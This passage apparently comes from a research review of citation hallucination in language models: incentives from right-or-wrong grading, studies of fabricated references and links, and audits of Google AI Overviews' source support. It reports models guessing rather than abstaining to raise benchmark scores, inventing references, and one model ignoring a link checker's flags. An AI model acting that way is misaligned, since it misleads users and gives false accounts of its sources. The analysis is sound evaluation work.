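Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess at uncertain references instead of answering "I don't know" because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. If each error subtracts one point, the second model scores 28 and the first still scores 60.

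If each error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining still scores zero, so guessing is better than abstaining only when p is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a guess, 30% sure | Expected score of a guess, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
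| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a model to grade answers on a scale and gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

Their 2026 paper tests how this affects a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But when each wrong answer lost a point, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

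The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models, even when there was no penalty. But stating the rule was not enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

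The experiment shows that the choice of score can make a more careful system look worse. It does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the more modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

Models can learn to abstain, at least on narrow questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

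Requests for references often make it awkward for a model to abstain. The prompt to GPT-4.1 required exactly five papers in a fixed data format, with no other text. The model could leave a field blank, but it had no easy way to indicate that it could recall only three papers. A grader who doesn't look the papers up will presumably also prefer five plausible references to three.

### Assumptions and objections

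The theory's simplifications mostly make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real training text contains errors and prompts can be misleading, so real error rates should be higher. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some complications could lower them, such as documents that state many facts and partial patterns among facts. References have some of these patterns, since an author who has written three papers on infant botulism is a likely author of a fourth.

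Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 theory also assumes a "fact" is simply a statement that the source of the training text can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though people often read the theory as proof that it is inevitable in general. They describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. The bound does not rule out such a system, because the system is badly calibrated.

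Das and Srivastava show that, under the same main assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone will not prevent this. The database avoids errors because it produces only statements from its training data.

It would be reasonable to restrict a language model to references that appear in its training text. A reference that appears nowhere in a very large body of text is probably false, so the model would lose little by never producing one. The same rule would severely limit its ordinary prose and arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala raise a similar puzzle. A model may safely produce "17 < 124398", though perhaps nobody has ever written it down, but it should not produce a new book title as if the book existed. They suggest that models might learn to tell these cases apart.

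### Errors with the right page available

The bounds concern what a model can learn from its training text, so they do not explain errors about a page it has just retrieved. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, since a system could check its answers against the page and discard any that do not match. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. That may explain some answers given after such a search, but not why a model finds the right page and misreports it.

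The theory also counts only false statements, so it does not cover unsupported citations attached to true ones.

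## How often models invent references and links

The theory does not predict how many references a model will invent, so researchers measure it. Most of them ask a model without web access for a list of papers and then look the papers up. In recent tests of this kind, between about one in ten and almost all of the references failed the check, depending on the model, the request and the check. Researchers who study systems with web access mostly check links, and they usually find that a few in every hundred are invented.

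### Papers recalled from memory

The 2023 paper *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* examined 636 references in short papers written by two OpenAI models. It found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten newer models from six developers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. None of the models could search the web. A program compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three scholarly indexes and gave each a score from 0 to 100, with 60% of the score based on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. The main analysis counts a citation as real if it scored 80 or more and as hallucinated otherwise. By that rule, 41.7% of the citations were hallucinated. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini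 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of the failed citations were probably to real papers. The title score is the number of words two titles share, divided by the number of different words in the two titles combined. If a model gives only the first five words of a real title that has ten different words, the title scores 50%, and the citation gets 70 points even if the authors and year are correct. Of the "hallucinated" citations, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1 mini with web search, look up 75 of these, and it judged 71 to be real, compared with only 8 of 75 lower-scoring citations. A cut-off of 65 is therefore a better guide to fabrication, and it reduces the overall rate to 17.4%.

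| Model | Citations | Scoring below 80 | Scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
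| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Both columns understate how badly the models do from memory, because some prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to pick the best five, which left little chance of inventing one. When the prompt asked for papers from memory, the rate at the stricter cut-off was 55.0% for the "most important and influential" papers on a topic and 74.1% for recent advances.

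The mix of prompts also casts doubt on GPT-5 mini's first place. With 101 topics, two versions of the memory prompt and three repetitions, each model got 606 memory prompts, and the published totals imply another 606 prompts with a supplied list. Five picks from each list would make 3,030 citations. GPT-5 mini gave only 3,555 citations in all, so it may have recalled only about 500 papers from memory. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may have learned to cite only when they are confident. But 406 of GPT-5 mini's citations failed the stricter check, and most of these presumably came from memory. If this arithmetic is right, most of its citations from memory were wrong.

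As a control, Naser also had each model explain the same topics with a prompt that told it not to cite papers, authors or references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser reports that no model volunteers references and concludes that requests for citations induce the fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. Testing whether models volunteer references would require a prompt that doesn't mention citations.

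*GhostCite* found higher rates with a more demanding prompt. It asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. Of 331,809 usable citations, 50.3% were invalid, meaning the program found no work with a title at least 90% similar to the cited one. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A manual check of 400 citations marked invalid confirmed 392 of them.

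The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 "realistic and credible" references and did not allow explanations, apologies or an empty list. This is a good way to provoke fabrication and compare models under strict constraints, but few people ask for references this way.

Two models appear in both studies. DeepSeek V3.1 failed for 14.2% of citations in *GhostCite* and 14.0% at Naser's looser cut-off, while Llama 4 Maverick failed for 45.8% and 11.8%. The studies used different prompts, fields and matching rules, so it is hard to say which difference explains Llama 4 Maverick's gap, and a single "hallucination rate" for that model would mean very little.

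*GhostCite* also repeated its requests with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average rate of invented references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help, because the study reached the models through a third-party service and notes that the setting may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

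### Recent papers, obscure topics and strict requests

References to recent papers are especially likely to be invalid. In *GhostCite*, 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those they dated to 2025. Some of the models finished training before most of the 2025 papers appeared, so their training data could not have included those papers. But all ten models in Naser's study did worse when prompted for recent advances than for influential papers, even though the recent prompt covered 2020 to 2025 and their training data should have included most of that period.

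The rate varies about as much by field as by date. At Naser's stricter cut-off, it was 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes more of its work behind paywalls. In *GhostCite*, the average across models ranged from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1, the best model overall, had rates of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in the category for other computer science.

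Fabrication rates also vary within a single discipline. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on better-known and lesser-known mental health topics. According to Naser's summary, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A psychiatrist who first tried the model on depression could easily trust it too much on other conditions.

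Extra conditions in a request can make a model's citations less reliable. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, published in March 2026, put 144 academic questions to four models without web access and collected 17,443 references. A program classed each reference as existing, fabricated or unresolved. The table compares a plain request for five references with one that also limited the publication years, usually to about the five years ending in 2025.

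| Model | Existing, plain request | Existing, year limit | Fabricated, plain request | Fabricated, year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the year limit, so a user who checked only the dates would have found few problems. The program could not resolve about half of all the references, which leaves a serious gap in these figures. When the researchers checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. The true fabrication rates are therefore probably much higher than the table shows.

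Asking for more references had a different effect from limiting them to recent years. A request for a survey with eight references, grouped by approach, raised the share of Claude Sonnet's references that exist from 38.1% to 47.5%. GPT-4o's share barely changed, and the two smaller models did worse. A survey lets the model cite famous papers, many of which a limit to recent years would rule out.

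Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also found more invalid or inconsistent references under stricter citation requirements. They examined 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, a small sample for four systems. Unconstrained requests more often produced unsupported claims instead of fabricated citations. A prompt that reduces fabricated references may therefore just shift the errors into the text, where they are harder to check.

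Invented references also vary more between attempts than real ones do. In Naser's study, references that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references that appeared in at least two runs. Agreement between models seemed even more informative. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. If these figures include the supplied lists, they overstate how well agreement identifies real references, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will often agree. *GhostCite*, which supplied no such lists, also found that valid references recurred more than invalid ones. Repeating a prompt is therefore an easy first filter, but it will miss some invented references because they also recur.

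### Links from systems with web access

A system that searches the web can copy addresses from its search results, so it should not need to invent any. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether such systems invent them anyway. They used answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, which another team had collected by June 2025. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 23,269 links between them. (The abstract gives 53,090 links, which apparently includes systems that they left out of the analysis.)

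Their test works as follows:

1. A program extracts every web address from the answer.
2. It asks each address's server for the status of the page. If the server rejects that type of request, the program requests the page itself.
3. An error code, a failed connection or a timeout counts as a dead link. The exception is code 403, "forbidden", which many publishers' sites send to any automated visitor.
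4. The program looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and accepts a copy from any date.
5. If the archive has a copy, the link counts as a stale URL. If it has none, the link counts as a hallucinated URL.

| System | Links | Dead | Of all links, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
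| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The evidence does not support Rao and colleagues' claim that their hallucination rates are conservative lower bounds. Their test counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page has disappeared and the archive never captured it. This error, which the paper acknowledges, inflates the rates.

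The paper's other arguments for a lower bound are not much stronger. One is that the test ignores links with code 403, some of which might be dead. But when the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, so the test misses almost no dead links by ignoring them. In the same check, about half of the links with connection errors also led to working sites, yet the main test counts such links as dead, and as hallucinated if the archive has no copy.

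Other errors lead to an undercount of invented links. Many sites return their home page when a requested page doesn't exist, so an invented address on such a site would be counted as live. Nobody has measured the net effect of these opposing errors here, so it is safer to treat the rates as rough estimates.

A simple calculation shows how much the archive's gaps could matter. Suppose it holds a share c of the real pages that the systems cited and that have since died. The stale links are then only that share of the real dead pages, and the corrected figure is

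hallucinated rate = dead rate − stale rate / c

OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links, including 6.6% stale ones. If the archive holds 80% of the real pages, the agent's hallucinated rate falls from 3.5% to about 1.9%. At 65%, it falls to roughly zero. Gemini's agent had 18.5% dead links, including 5.2% stale ones, and the same two assumptions give hallucinated rates of 12.0% and 10.5%. The low rates in the table are therefore sensitive to how complete the archive is, but incomplete archiving is unlikely to account for Gemini's high rate.

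Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate links at higher rates than other systems, but their data are weak evidence for this because they cover only two agents, with very different rates. The pooled rate for the two agents was 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight other systems. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the pooled rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had the third-lowest rate of the ten systems.

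Gemini's agent also cited more links per report than OpenAI's, so the gap in the number of hallucinated links is wider than the gap in percentages. Its reports had 113 links on average, about 15 of them hallucinated by the test's criteria, while OpenAI's had 41, with one or two hallucinated. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may blend address patterns from pages it has retrieved, while OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They could not test this without access to the systems' internals.

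None of the roughly 110 dead links in the four smaller OpenAI samples had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models write addresses without retrieving them. They may be right, but a fault in extracting the addresses could produce the same pattern, since a stray character at the end of a real address can make both the page request and the archive lookup fail. İlter's first audit of reference lists contained a similar error with DOIs.

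The range of 3% to 13% also depends on which systems the researchers kept. They left out 13 of the 23 systems in the original collection. Three of the excluded systems had hallucination rates of 100%, which Rao and colleagues treat as a sign that they had not really searched the web.

### Dead links by field

To compare academic fields, Rao and colleagues put 2,177 expert-written questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all with search. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini in the latter field.

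These rates cover all dead links, with no separate count of hallucinated ones. The researchers took the links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers, so the models cannot have invented them. The field comparison, including Claude's 17% for medical links, therefore mostly shows how often each tool returns out-of-date or unreachable pages, not how often the model invents links.

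GPT-5.1's rate depends partly on how its Reddit links are counted. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, so the researchers tried some of the 15,273 links by hand and then counted all of them as working. Excluding these links raises the rate from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs a simplified archive test on a link and reports it as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. The models answered 435 of the expert questions and could check their links, replace bad ones and check again. (Google's interface did not allow both tools at once, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a second step.)

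| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the "under 1%" figure probably overstates it. A separate breakdown lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and another 1.8% as probably hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%. That breakdown covers every link the model proposed, so it may include some the model later dropped.

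The tool also classified 10% to 20% of the links as unknown. When the researchers opened 600 unknown links from the earlier test in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links were dead after the repair, each model would have roughly one to two percentage points more dead links than the table shows.

The tool helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links still failed. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software remove bad links, which would work even when the model ignores the results. Rao and colleagues also suggest restricting models to addresses they have visited, which would prevent invented links. Neither method would show that a page supports the sentence citing it.

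### Wrong details despite web search

A model can find the right paper through search and still write a faulty reference. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing in March 2026. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and one or two author names, and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists.

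Of the 2,793 entries, 50.9% were correct in every detail. Most errors were modest. Of 23,103 individual details, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. The rest were partly correct or belonged to another paper. The prompt always named a real paper, so the study measured how often these models corrupt references, not how often they invent a whole work.

The scoring required only the first author's surname to match. Requiring every surname to match lowers the accuracy of the author field from 90.7% to 79.6%, so the share of completely correct entries would be lower too.

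Accuracy depended heavily on how well known and how old the paper was. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 82.0% for little-cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. On the newest papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Page numbers fared worst and were correct for only 41.4% of the newest papers.

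Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The models searched for over 97% of the newest papers, so failure to search doesn't explain their errors on these. But the study's data suggest that the difficulty of finding new papers also matters. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, so it could not have remembered any of the newest AI papers. It still did much better on those from 2025 (59.7%) than on those from 2026 (34.6%), probably because search engines had indexed more of the older ones.

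In a second step, the researchers looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the model revise its entry to match the record. This raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been correct.

### From requested citations to ordinary use

None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is among the newest tested. Later models may well do better, but newer models don't always improve. In Naser's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both cut-offs, with 22.8% against 19.2% at the looser one.

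The studies also do not measure how often an ordinary user sees an invented reference. In the memory tests, a model that cannot search must list a set number of papers, usually in a fixed format. Ordinary users ask many questions that call for no reference, and many of the products they use can search. For this reason, *GhostCite* describes its rates as a controlled baseline. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a sample of real conversations that shows when people asked for sources and whether the product searched.

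Tests of models citing from memory would still matter if products searched most of the time. If a product searched for nine out of ten requests for references, and invented 3% of references when it searched and 40% when it did not, it would invent 6.7% overall. More than half of those would come from the one request in ten without a search. These numbers are made up, but the gap between the two rates is realistic. A user deciding how far to trust a reference should first find out whether the system searched for it, which some products make hard to see.

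The comparisons within each study are more useful than the rates. Several studies, using different models and ways of checking references, found that references are less reliable for recent work and less prominent topics. People most need help finding these references, because a researcher can usually name the famous papers in her field without a model and is more likely to ask about a narrow topic or the last two years.

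## Whether cited pages support what AI search engines say

Researchers who check whether cited pages support AI search engines' claims have reached very different figures, even for the same product. Three audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026 put the share of supported claims at roughly 57%, 67% and 89%. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions the auditors asked and the text they compared with each claim.

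### The first audit of AI search engines

A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which defined citation recall and citation precision, tested four engines in February and March of that year. Each engine received 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators found that, on average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). They also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

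| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the average recall. The other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was higher for Google searches that had a short factual answer (63.4%) than for the essay questions (44.3%), which rarely have an answer on any single page.

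The engine with the most accurate citations was rated least useful, and the one with the least accurate citations was rated most useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and usefulness, and conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the four pairs of averages in the table give the same correlation, so it apparently rests on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28. The correlation also compares engines with each other, so it does not show that any one engine's more useful answers had worse citations.

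The researchers' explanation is that copying from a page makes a citation accurate but can make the answer less relevant. Bing Chat copied most closely. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer the question.

### Medical answers with and without web search

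The medical study Stanford HAI described in 2024 appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2025 as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It used a program called SourceCheckup, which generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and checks every statement against the sources. The version Stanford HAI described covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs.

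Four of those five models gave many invalid web addresses, but the fifth, which searched the web first, did not. Search was much less effective at ensuring that sources supported the answers. In the published study, between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was near the low end, with nearly half of its responses not fully supported and about 30% of its individual statements unsupported. Independent assessments by doctors backed up these results.

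The 30% is high given that any source in the response could count as support for a statement.

### Search and deep research modes

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary AI search engines with deep research agents, which read more pages, on 303 questions. Its results are as of 27 August 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions, often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

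The study scored nine systems on eight measures: one-sidedness, overconfidence, relevance, uncited sources, unsupported statements, how many sources were necessary, citation accuracy, and citation thoroughness. The two that matter most here are unsupported statements and citation accuracy. A statement is unsupported if it is relevant to the question but none of the sources listed with the answer supports it. Citation accuracy is close to citation precision.

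| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did much better on both measures in deep research mode than in web search. You.com and Perplexity had far more unsupported statements in deep research than in their ordinary search modes, where the share was between 23% and 47%. Their citation accuracy was not clearly lower in deep research. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 68% across the search modes of Bing, You.com and Perplexity, and You.com's deep research mode scored above 68%. The study did not test an ordinary search mode for Gemini.

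The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy. The lower end seems to come from the 40.3% given for Gemini in the text, but the results table lists 50.3%. GPT-5's web search, at 31.4%, is below the range.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements, of which about 7 were relevant. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, only about one answer in six contained a relevant statement with support. But the same answers had about 6 citations each, and 58% of citations were accurate, so more than 3 per answer supported their statement. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements, but under the grading instructions cited sentences are almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three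 different measures, which is an odd coincidence.

The grader also adds uncertainty. A model made about 80,000 judgments of support. People also judged 100 of these cases, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's, which the study calls moderate. It is reasonable to conclude that deep research modes differed widely in August 2025, but not to rely on a figure like 97.5%.

### Accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews

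The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, gives the main results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

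Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%. Together these figures divide all the answers into three groups:

| Answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
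| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

The first row is 0.85 × 0.63 for October and 0.91 × 0.44 for February. Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. By these numbers, Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check.

Oumi labeled an overview "ungrounded" if even one of its claims was unsupported, but judged correctness only on the question asked. An overview could therefore give the right date, link to a page that confirms it, and still be ungrounded because of an unsupported detail in its last sentence.

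Incorrect answers can also come with good sources. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Google also said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in 1986, but the Wikipedia page Google cited gave both years, so a grader could have found support for the wrong answer.

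### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told the Times that the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers. According to Oumi, Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions.

This objection applies mainly to the accuracy figures. A mistake in the answer key can make a correct overview look wrong, but it doesn't change whether a cited page supports a sentence. Such mistakes also don't easily explain the changes over time, since Oumi used the same questions in both months. Oumi adds that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about 3%.

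The other objection, that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", is stronger. SimpleQA consists of challenging factual questions, and most people presumably search for easier things. This especially weakens the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA. In a study described below, only 13.7% of trending searches produced an overview. At that rate, the figure would be about 7 million, even before allowing for easier questions.

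A more serious problem with the support figures is that Oumi compared the overviews only with the specific passages that many of Google's links point to, not with the full pages. It left out queries unless every citation had such a passage. A claim supported by the next paragraph of the page would have counted as unsupported, though a reader who clicked the link could easily have found the evidence.

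Oumi's results weakly suggest that this matters. Oumi found that 67% of claims were supported and about half of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If the overviews with an unsupported claim were about as long as the rest, only about a third of their claims were supported. That would be surprisingly low for text written from the cited pages, but less surprising if a short passage often covers only the main fact.

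The check on the grader was also small. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, as the grader and had a person review its judgments on 25 accurate overviews. The reviewer found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Even small error rates can matter when one failed claim is enough to fail an overview. If a grader wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, an overview with ten supported claims would fail 26% of the time.

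The rise from 37% to 56% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone because Oumi used the same method both times. Part of the rise could still come from longer overviews, which have more room for unsupported claims, or from a change in how Google selects passages.

### Trending searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) partly test Google's objection about real searches. They ran 55,393 trending searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. The model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each overview into single facts and compared each fact with the full text of every page the overview cited.

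The cited pages supported 89.0% of 98,020 claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering lunar orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. If the missing pages supported every doubtful claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because forecast pages often changed before the researchers saved them.

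The choice of grader may have had the opposite effect. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared three graders on claims attributed to YouTube videos, and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected only about a third as many claims as GPT-5.2. In the trending-search study, two human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 Grok verdicts, but only 40 of those verdicts were on claims Grok had accepted.

Google's objection therefore looks partly right. On trending searches, the share of unsupported claims was 11%, compared with 33% in Oumi's test. However, only 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported, so 58% still had at least one claim that failed. This is no better than Oumi's result for whole overviews. (Xu and colleagues compare their 11% with a range of 50% to 90% from the SourceCheckup study, which they describe as a share of statements. It is a share of responses, so the comparable figure is 58%.)

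Trending searches are not typical either. More than half of the searches were about sports, and only 74 of the overviews were about health. A representative sample of Google searches would settle the matter, and Google could best provide one.

### Health questions in September 2026

The most recent audit of AI Overviews found much weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google from 16 to 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

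Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an openly available model from Oumi, to check 12,175 statements against the pages cited for them. It judged 47.1% to be supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67 to be supported, and the published counts imply that HallOumi accepted 51 of those and 3 of the other 33. Its sensitivity to support was therefore 76.1%, and it wrongly accepted 9.1% of unsupported statements. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives

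(0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567

or 56.7%, which matches the study's corrected estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the sample is so small.

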